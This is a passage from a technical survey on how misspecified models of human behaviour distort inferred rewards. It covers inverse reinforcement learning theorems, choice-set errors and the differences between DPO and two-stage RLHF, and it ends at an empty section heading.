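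The bound is useful only if c is not too small. Suppose the learner must infer x, the value of slowing down on the icy bridge minus the value of holding speed. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of slowing down. It is 0.25 when x = 0, 0.0066 when x = 5 and 0.000045 when x = 10. The curvature is close to zero for large x because p is already close to 1, so if x can be arbitrarily large, no positive c works.

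Rarely visited states cause another problem. Hong and colleagues require positive curvature in every state, but a choice between two roads at a junction gives no information about x, so the curvature there is zero. We can repair the argument by averaging the curvature over the record. If x lies between −5 and 5 and the bridge makes up 1% of decisions, the average is at least 0.01 × 0.0066 = 0.000066, so 2/c is about 30,000. A visit-weighted KL of 0.001 nats then allows an error of up to 5.5 in x, which is enough to turn a preference for slowing down into a preference for holding speed.

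The real error would be smaller. A driver with x = 5 who slows down on 93% of crossings, instead of the predicted 99.3%, produces a visit-weighted KL of about 0.001. The learner infers that x is about 2.6, which is too low but still positive. It would infer a negative x only if the driver held speed on more than half of the crossings. Even then, the visit-weighted KL could be as low as 0.018, because the bridge appears so rarely in the record.

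Strong log-concavity also fails if two very different rewards explain the same action. Hong and colleagues' counterexample is a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up from the centre is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who keeps going up could have a θ of 0 or of 10, and a very small modelling error can determine which one the learner picks. Hong and colleagues expect the condition to hold for many natural kinds of human error, but they warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could end up with "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it."

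They also bound the modelling error caused by a wrong discount factor or a false belief about how the world works. These bounds are loose. Suppose there are two actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the demonstrator uses 0.9. The bound on the visit-weighted KL is then 3.6 nats, but a model that gives both actions a probability of one half has a KL of at most 0.69 nats. The two discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.0017 for the bound to fall below that.

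### Gridworlds and a landing game

The theory didn't establish how often its conditions hold, so Hong and colleagues also ran experiments. The first used three grids, each eight squares by four, with walls, lava, a goal and a nearer "waypoint". The agent could stop at the waypoint for a reward of 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to the goal for a reward of 3. On average, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to estimate only the reward for reaching the goal, from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

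The researchers then made the simulated demonstrator increasingly irrational. Some demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong, so they headed for the goal too confidently. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. The visit-weighted KL and the squared error in the inferred reward both grew as these biases increased. A small KL always went with a small error, and the error grew less than proportionally to the KL.

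The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of the sideways thrust or had not finished learning to play. The results followed the same pattern as in the earlier experiments.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the human policy, with no sign that a small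 modelling error caused a very bad inference.

This is encouraging, but the test was quite favourable to the learner. The learner's models improved by moving in a straight line towards the correct answer, whereas a psychologist's new theory may fix one mistake and introduce another. The demonstrations came from a single policy that imitated the average of ten people, so the experiment did not test whether the learner could cope with differences between them. And because only one number was unknown, the learner could not explain a strange manoeuvre by inferring an unusual reward.

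These experiments all measured the error in the inferred number, but none measured how well a machine would perform if it optimised the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues explain that in some environments a small difference between rewards causes a large loss. They could not bound that loss without knowing where the machine will act, so they bounded the error in the parameters instead.

### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

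Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee when it considers every possible reward. They define a *behavioural model* as a rule that turns each reward into a policy. An example is the Boltzmann formula with a particular β, discount factor and set of dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator follows a model g and the learner assumes a model f. If the true reward is R*, the learner looks for a reward R such that

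f(R) = g(R*).

The model f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if every reward the learner could find in this way is within a distance ε of the true one, whatever the true reward is. The definition also requires that the learner come within ε when its model is correct, that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f and g differ.

The equation requires the inferred reward to reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly, so the visit-weighted KL is zero. As Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper, the Boltzmann formula can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, provided that the learner can choose any reward. A learner with enough freedom can therefore fit almost any behaviour perfectly, including behaviour that comes from a bias that its model omits. The inferred reward can then be wrong even though the fit is perfect, and a statistical test for misspecification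 would not detect the problem.

A wrong value of β is still harmless if the driver's true β is the same in every situation, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error for which the Boltzmann model always preserves the whole ranking. But suppose the driver's β is 1 at junctions and 2 on the icy bridge. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers that slowing down on the bridge is worth 10 more than holding speed, instead of 5, so it overestimates how much the bridge matters compared with the junctions.

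The Boltzmann model tolerates much more modelling error if we only want the inferred reward to have the correct optimal policies in the original environment. The demonstrator then only needs to take the best actions most often in every state and each of the others sometimes. The driver with two values of β meets this condition, and so do many other imperfect drivers. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no such tolerance for any modelling error.

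When Skalse and Abate allow small errors in the ranking, they find that the Boltzmann model tolerates exactly those demonstrators who behave as the formula predicts for some reward close to their own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses imperfect experts under a similar assumption, that a single nearby reward explains their behaviour in every environment. The analysis covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the task or whose choices are noisier than the learner assumes. For noise, the bound on the expert's loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% error in the assumed noise level contributes one twenty-fifth as much to the bound as a 50% error.

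### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly correct rankings of policies, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They explain why with a three-state environment in which an agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one. This is like choosing between driving straight to work and stopping at a petrol station on the way.

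Suppose Ann and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.9, and driving straight to work is worth 0 to each of them. The table shows what they get from the other route.

| | Home to station | Station to work | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 | Value with a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −17 | 20 | 1 | −1 |

Ben's rewards are Ann's with 20 added to the second step and 0.9 × 20 = 18 subtracted from the first. This is potential shaping, so the two changes cancel when the discount factor is 0.9. Ann and Ben then behave identically, and under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, each stops at the station 73% of the time. But with a discount factor of 0.8, the changes don't cancel, and Ben's rewards favour driving straight to work.

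Now suppose a learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.8. It sees the same behaviour from Ann and Ben, so it has no basis for inferring different rewards. Under the learner's discount factor, their true rewards rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. Any reward the learner infers is therefore at least 0.5 away from either Ann's reward or Ben's. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for any two different discount factors, however close, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. No model that ignores potential shaping can then guarantee an error below 0.5, and all the standard models ignore it.

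A wrong reward of this kind doesn't necessarily cause wrong behaviour. If the learner infers Ann's reward for Ben and plans with the same discount factor of 0.8, it stops at the station, as Ben wants, because its two mistakes cancel. But correcting only one of them can cause wrong behaviour. For example, the learner could also explain Ben's behaviour perfectly with a reward of 17 for going to the station and −20 for going on to work, since 17 − 0.8 × 20 = 1. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9, the value of stopping becomes 17 − 18 = −1, and the learner drives past the station.

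The example also shows that the theorem depends on large rewards that nearly cancel. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, Ben's rewards would have to be about −179 and 200 to have the same effect, and a smaller error in the discount factor would require even larger rewards that cancel even more closely. If we knew that no single reward was larger than 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of stopping by at most 0.2.

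### A slippery grid

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for a learner that is wrong about the dynamics. Their example is a grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. On a firm floor, the agent always moves in its chosen direction. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right, and the other directions work the same way.

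The reward depends on how the agent actually moves. Suppose one person gets 1 for any move to the right, including diagonal ones, and −1 for any move to the left. Another person gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving straight up or down earns both people nothing. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 to both people on average, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 for the second person. Trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down is worth 0. The two people therefore behave identically on the slippery floor, but on the firm floor the first wants to go right and the second wants to go left.

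A learner that watches the two people on the slippery floor but believes it is firm will conclude that both like moving right. In fact, the person who likes diagonal moves dislikes moving straight right. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist even if the learner is wrong by only a tiny amount about the outcome of one action in one state. As with the discount factor, a smaller error requires more extreme rewards. If only one move in a hundred slipped, the person who dislikes moving straight right would need a reward of 199 for each diagonal move to the right.

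### Opposite rewards, almost the same behaviour

A third theorem does not depend on any particular parameter. Skalse and Abate call a model *separating* if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. They prove that a model tolerates all small changes in the demonstrator's policy if and only if it is separating. A model is continuous if a sufficiently small change in the reward's numbers causes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is separating when we measure the distance between rewards by STARC and between policies by ordinary numerical distance.

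Dividing the driver's true reward by 100 gives one reward, and negating that gives a second, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Under the first, slowing down on the bridge is worth 0.05 more than holding speed, so the driver slows down 51.2% of the time. Under the second, it is worth 0.05 less, so the driver slows down 48.8% of the time. A small bias or an unlucky sample could make a driver with one reward look like a driver with the other.

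This case is not very worrying, because the person hardly cares what happens. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that we can't fix the problem by requiring the reward to have a minimum size. Irrelevant additions, such as a constant bonus for both actions on the bridge, can make any reward as large as we like. Setting a minimum on what remains after removing these additions would help, since it would exclude people who are almost indifferent to everything.

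But people with strong preferences can also behave alike. Suppose one driver values the main road over the side street by 10 and slowing down over holding speed by 500, while another values them by 500 and 10 respectively. Each driver takes the better action at least 99.995% of the time in both situations, so their policies are almost identical. Their rewards are about 0.69 apart because they disagree about which preference to give up when they can't satisfy both.

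### Why the two answers differ

Hong and colleagues' bound and Skalse and Abate's theorems cover some of the same mistakes, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, but their conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the learner considers | A set in which one reward fits best and the fit worsens in every direction | Every possible reward, unless stated otherwise |
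| Fit to the demonstrator | Can be imperfect | Perfect |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Result | Bound on the average error over possible records | Guarantee that must hold for every true reward |

The first difference matters most. In the petrol station example, the learner can add any amount of potential shaping without affecting the fit, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Strong log-concavity rules out flat directions. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, the learner had to infer a single number and could not add shaping, so there was no shaping for a wrong discount factor to amplify. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that restricting the rewards can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition can earn a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

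Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues' work. The first is that the numerical distance between rewards is a poor guide to whether they favour the same policies. The second is that the work assumes a unique best fit, when in most real problems several rewards fit equally well. The third is that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues had already acknowledged the first two as limitations. The third seems fair, because a saturated choice or a rarely visited state easily makes c tiny. The first has less force when the unknown is something like the position of a landing pad, where a small numerical error does mean a small mistake about what the person wants.

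Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the learner would do well for nearly every reward that a person might actually have. Their theorems therefore do not show how often a learner would choose a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that one way to make the analysis more realistic is to find a set of rewards that contains the true one with 95% probability. If the learner prefers rewards in that set and the model is robust within it, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. A preference for simple rewards could work this way, as it would exclude rewards like that of the driver who gets −179 and then 200. However, we would need good evidence that human preferences are simple in the relevant sense.

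Other researchers sometimes omit these qualifications. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which presents a method that learns from behaviour without assuming a fixed model of it, cites Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward. They proved only that a wrong model usually comes without a guarantee about the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their longer treatment of the subject, also cites a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues that partly supports each side. Wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but the errors became smaller as the models improved.

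### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they don't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, if a driver crosses an icy bridge because they don't know about a tunnel, a learner that assumes the driver knows about the tunnel will infer that they prefer the bridge.

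Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a random set, and the robot interpreted the demonstration using a different set. They then compared the resulting policy with the one the robot would have chosen using the person's real set. They tested five kinds of mistake, with 24 trials each.

| Best route overall | Routes the robot assumes | Mean regret |
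|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Only some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | All of the person's routes and others | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Some of the person's routes and others | −0.001 |
| Not available to the person | All of the person's routes and others | 0.228 |
| Not available to the person | Some of the person's routes and others | 2.059 |

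The regret can be negative because a mistaken belief about the options sometimes leads the robot closer to the true reward. For the kinds of mistake in the first two rows, Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel on average. The person chooses the same route from either set, so if the person's set and the robot's are just as likely to be the other way round, each case where the mistake does harm is matched by an equally likely case where it helps by the same amount.

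The median regret was zero for all five kinds of mistake, so the mistake did no harm in a typical trial. But the last row has a mean of 2.059, and its worst trial had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for all 24 trials. In these trials, the person may have only bad routes to choose from, and the robot may assume that better ones were available while overlooking the worse ones the person rejected. The person's choice then looks to the robot like the worst option. In one case, the person picked the route with slightly less lava, and the robot concluded that they wanted a long route with as much lava as possible.

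The sets of routes were random, so these averages are a poor estimate of what would happen with real people. Freedman and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person assumed that the task had to end at the goal, and so considered only routes that led there, all of which crossed lava. The robot's model of the person's options also included one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra route was enough to cause a regret of 0.666.

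### Newer tests

In more recent experiments, the result also depends on the kind of mistake. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that infers a reward from comparisons but has inaccurate beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The researchers set the size of this inaccuracy directly and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons reduced the random error in the reward but did not remove the bias caused by the wrong beliefs. A larger inaccuracy usually, but not always, led to a larger error in the reward. As in Hong and colleagues' results, the error increased gradually and was measured as the numerical distance between parameters.

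*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* tests whether a learner with wrong assumptions can always find a reward that explains biased behaviour. The researchers gave a standard learner 100 simulated trips by a driver with limited attention. Even the best-fitting combination of extra rewards, noise levels and discount factor did not capture the driver's behaviour. A poor fit like this gives the designer a chance to notice that the model is wrong. The researchers had looked for a scenario in which this would happen, so the result does not show how common such failures are. This learner could also adjust only a few numbers, whereas Skalse and Abate's can choose any reward and fit the behaviour perfectly.

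## Does the same thing happen when language models learn from comparisons?

Companies that train chatbots often show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Here the prompt is the state and the response is the action. One popular training method fits a reward to these judgments much as the driver's car does, except that the weights depend on how often annotators compared each pair of responses.

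### From comparisons to a policy

The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β = 1. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then

P(annotator prefers y to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

As with the driver's choices, only differences in reward matter.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually uses this model in two stages. The first stage trains a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The second stage trains the language model to maximise

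average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is the language model as it was before this training. The penalty strength τ, which papers usually write as β, determines how far the new policy can move from the reference policy. Without a penalty, the policy could drift towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

If the policy can give any probability to any response, the best one multiplies each reference probability by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around. Any policy π is the best one for the reward

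r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. This is the policy's *implicit reward*. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the annotators' choices are as probable as possible. This makes the separate reward model unnecessary, and the language model no longer has to generate new responses throughout training.

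The shortcut assumes that the policy can be anything at all. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others, and some rewards don't correspond to any policy the network can express. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. On average, its loss on a pair is the unpredictability of the annotators' choices, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between their choices and the model's predictions. DPO therefore minimises

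Σ n(y, z) × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities),

where n(y, z) is the number of times annotators compared y with z, and the sum runs over all pairs and prompts. In other words, DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that its policies can express. As in White's 1982 result, the weights affect the answer only if the true reward is not among them.

### Three responses and one parameter

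Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. The implicit reward is (a, −a, 0), with a = τθ, so the policy can make response 1 more likely only by making response 2 less likely.

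| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference the policy can express | True probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2a | 0.269 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −a | 0.881 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | a | 0.731 |

A negative value of a would correctly rank response 2 first, and the first two pairs favour a negative value. But the third pair favours a positive value, because response 1 is better than response 3.

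To see which side wins, we start at a = 0, where the policy predicts 50% for every pair. When the predicted difference for a pair rises slightly, its KL divergence changes at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the true one. For the first pair, the difference is 2a, so the rate per unit of a is 2 × (0.5 − 0.269) = 0.462. For the second it is −(0.5 − 0.881) = 0.381, and for the third it is 0.5 − 0.731 = −0.231. The total is

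0.462 × n₁₂ + 0.381 × n₂₃ − 0.231 × n₁₃.

The weighted sum of divergences is bowl-shaped in a, so its minimum is at a positive a exactly when this slope is negative. That happens when

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

DPO then gives the second-best response a higher probability than the best one. The next table shows the results for three sets of counts.

| Ratio n₁₂ : n₂₃ : n₁₃ | a | Average reward, τ = 1 | Average reward, τ = 10 |
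|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

In the last row, DPO exactly fits the only pair in the data, so a = 1. With τ = 10, θ is 0.1, the three probabilities are 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.968. The pair does not include response 2, but DPO still makes that response less likely.

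In the middle row, annotators compare every pair and the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability, so no response or pair is missing from the data. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change a. Gopalan and colleagues point out that good coverage of the responses is therefore not enough to make DPO reliable. When they ran this case with counts of 5, 5 and 50, the probability of the best response fell from 33% to 21%.

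Two-stage training does better here if its reward model learns the true rewards. Staying at the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy in the second stage never has a lower average reward than the reference policy. With τ = 10, the second stage gives θ ≈ −0.053, which raises the average reward to about 1.018.

Comparing every pair the same number of times fixes this example, but not every version of it. Suppose the reference policy starts at θ = 2, so response 1 has a probability of 87% and response 2 only 1.6%. With equal counts and τ = 1, DPO correctly moves probability away from response 1 and towards response 2. But response 2 is so rare that most of the probability response 1 loses goes to response 3, the worst one, and the average reward falls from about 0.90 to 0.87. In a talk about the result, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan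 (2025) warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that some changes to the reward don't affect which limited policy is best. If τ is large, the policy moves only a little, and the best move depends only on how the average reward changes as the parameters change. In the example, raising θ slightly from zero changes the average reward at a rate of (r₁ − r₂)/3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2, or any amount to the reward of response 3, therefore doesn't affect the best move.

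AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward and allows only combinations of numbers that leave the best move unchanged. The learner can then express every possible reward for three responses in the form (a + c, −a + c, d). The true reward (1, 2, 0) corresponds to a = −0.5, c = 1.5 and d = 0. The fit is now exact, so the counts no longer affect a, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. After training, AuxDPO discards c and d and keeps the policy.

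With τ = 10, this gives θ = −0.05 and an average reward of 1.017, almost the same as accurate two-stage training. But the argument is only approximate when the policy can move further. With τ = 1, AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 1.20, while two-stage training with the true reward would reach about 1.42. AuxDPO still does much better than DPO, which scores 0.90 with the unbalanced counts.

Gopalan and colleagues then tested AuxDPO on three language models with two benchmarks. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the better response the higher score. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model before training. "Same data" means the researchers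 trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest, and "other data" means they trained on UltraFeedback, a separate collection of comparisons.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, same data | AuxDPO, same data | DPO, other data | AuxDPO, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench v2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
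| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench v2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench v2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, although another method, IPO, did better than both in one of them. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself. It got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. On law questions, DPO reduced the score from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%.

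### What the benchmarks leave open

These results show that AuxDPO is useful, but not that it works by removing misspecification. Nobody knows the true reward behind UltraFeedback, so the experiments couldn't measure regret or check whether DPO had demoted the best responses under that reward. The researchers also didn't vary how often each pair appeared in the language-model data, which would have tested the role of the weights directly. The tables compare AuxDPO only with other one-stage methods, so they don't show whether it comes closer to what two-stage training would produce.

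Another experiment supports the explanation. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each network they trained, from a quarter of its layers to all of them, and also tried training only the last layer or a small add-on to it. If a lack of expressiveness causes the problem, AuxDPO should help most when the fewest parameters can change. They report that it did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings. However, AuxDPO also helped when they trained the whole network.

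That last result is harder to explain by misspecification. AuxDPO's constraint holds exactly only if the responses' gradients, each weighted by its extra number, sum to zero. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on batches of four pairs, or eight responses, per device. Eight gradients with 8 billion entries each will almost never cancel unless all the weights are zero, and in that case AuxDPO is the same as DPO. In practice, the researchers impose the constraint only approximately and keep the extra numbers away from zero. Some of the improvement in large models may therefore have another cause. For example, the extra numbers might compensate for mistakes in the annotators' labels.

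### Are large models expressive enough?

The same count of parameters suggests that a large model can fit almost any rewards for the responses in its training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise expect networks with very many parameters to have only a small expressiveness gap in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. But there are far more possible responses than parameters, so the network still can't set every probability independently. For a large model, a reversal like the one in the three-response example therefore seems less likely among the training pairs than among responses that nobody compared.

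Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can fit its training data and still generalise in an unexpected way. They compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models built from the same language model and trained on the same data. In one task, the better response to a description of a network was a closed route visiting every point exactly once. Both kinds of reward ranked all the training pairs correctly, and on new pairs the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the ordinary one 98.0%. This shows that a lack of capacity need not prevent an implicit reward from ranking responses well. It doesn't prove that the true reward was expressible, because ranking every pair correctly doesn't require the exact choice probabilities.

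Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. They explain that an implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words, so training that raises the reward of one response can leave unchanged or even lower the reward of another that means the same thing. A larger model might fit the training comparisons better without correcting this.

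Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's problems to the reference policy instead. The best policy's log-odds between two responses are the reference policy's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by τ. Suppose the reference policy makes the better response 100 times less likely than the worse one, and the difference in reward and τ are both 1. Training then multiplies the odds by only e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the better response is still about 37 times less likely. DPO's loss can fall throughout training even though the final policy usually gives the worse response.

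This is a real problem for anyone who starts from a poor model, but DPO's shortcut doesn't cause it. If the policy can be anything and the Bradley–Terry model is right, two-stage training gives the same odds of 37 to 1, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Yang and colleagues accept that two-stage training produces such a policy, but describe it as the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference. They change the objective by adding constraints to ensure that the policy favours the better response, whereas AuxDPO tries to achieve the original objective with a limited policy.

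### Does a separate reward model solve the problem?

Two-stage training avoids the reversal in the three-response example only because we assumed its reward model could express the true rewards. If the reward model, too, can express only rewards of the form (a, −a, 0), fitting it minimises the same weighted KL divergence and gives the same a. When the data compare only responses 1 and 3 and τ = 10, the second stage then produces the same policy as DPO, with the same average reward of 0.968.

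Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this is true in general, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure performance by the true reward minus the usual penalty.

| What the networks can express | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | They tie |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Two-stage training, or a tie |
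| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither, with equally limited networks | They tie |
| Neither, with one network more limited than the other | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues tested some of these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. They used another GPT-2 model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave the second stage the true reward, two-stage training did better than DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. The experiments are small, but the results match the theory.

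Shi and colleagues argue that a policy usually needs more capacity than a reward model, because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the first token well, the policy has to represent how good the responses that follow from it are likely to be, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. But a reward model that is much smaller than the policy may lose the advantage of needing less capacity. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier system that used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

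The reward model can also need less data because its task is simpler. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of roughly (k ln d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least roughly d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. So two-stage training can do better even when both networks are expressive enough, but a separate reward model doesn't help if it can't express the reward.

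### When annotators disagree

Even a network that can express every reward is misspecified if the annotators' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that, for a group of annotators, the model assumes everyone shares the same underlying scores. It also assumes that differences in their choices come from personal biases that follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, for every prompt and response. A group with two opposing tastes can easily violate these assumptions.

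Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a medium one and a medium answer to a long one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. Short beats both medium and long 60% of the time, and medium always beats long. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for short, 1.55 for medium and 0 for long. Medium gets the highest reward, and these rewards imply that short beats it only 42% of the time. A larger network could not correct this, because no set of rewards, with one for each answer, produces all three percentages.

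*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains which answer comes first in such cases. Fitting one reward to people with different preferences amounts to using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its real one, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must be in the same order as the real win rates. In the example, the real win rates are 60% for short, 70% for medium and 20% for long.

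The Borda count favours what *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support. This isn't necessarily bad, since nobody in the example puts the medium answer last. But the result depends on which comparisons the company collects. Suppose it draws both answers in each pair at random, with short and medium equally likely. Medium comes first only if more than a fifth of the answers drawn are long. Below that, short comes first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's loss contains the same sampling weights when the annotators' win rates don't come from any reward.

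Annotators can also exploit this rule. If the 60% who prefer short answers pretend to like medium answers least, the win rates become 60% for short, 40% for medium and 50% for long, so their favourite ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF.

A more serious problem is that a comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 90% of annotators slightly prefer a recipe with peanuts and the other 10% reject it because they are allergic to peanuts. The fitted reward puts the peanut recipe ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, just as it would if the 10% only disliked the taste. If the prompt doesn't mention allergies, a model trained on this reward will favour the peanut recipe for everyone.

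Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for information like this, which affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In experiments with chatbots, it detected hidden context and made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In the recipe example, a developer could see from a wide range of scores that people disagree, but the comparisons would still not show that some of them are allergic.

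## When does a good fit guarantee a good policy?

A machine that optimises H1 crosses the icy bridge at full speed, even though H1 fits the driver's record well. The machine could instead copy the behaviour that H1 predicts, including the mistakes. A small enough KL divergence between the driver's behaviour and H1's predictions then limits how much worse the machine can be than the driver.

Under a reward hypothesis, the *noisy policy* takes each action with its Boltzmann probability, while the optimal policy always takes the best action. H1's noisy policy still slows down on 26.9% of crossings.

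### From KL divergence to value

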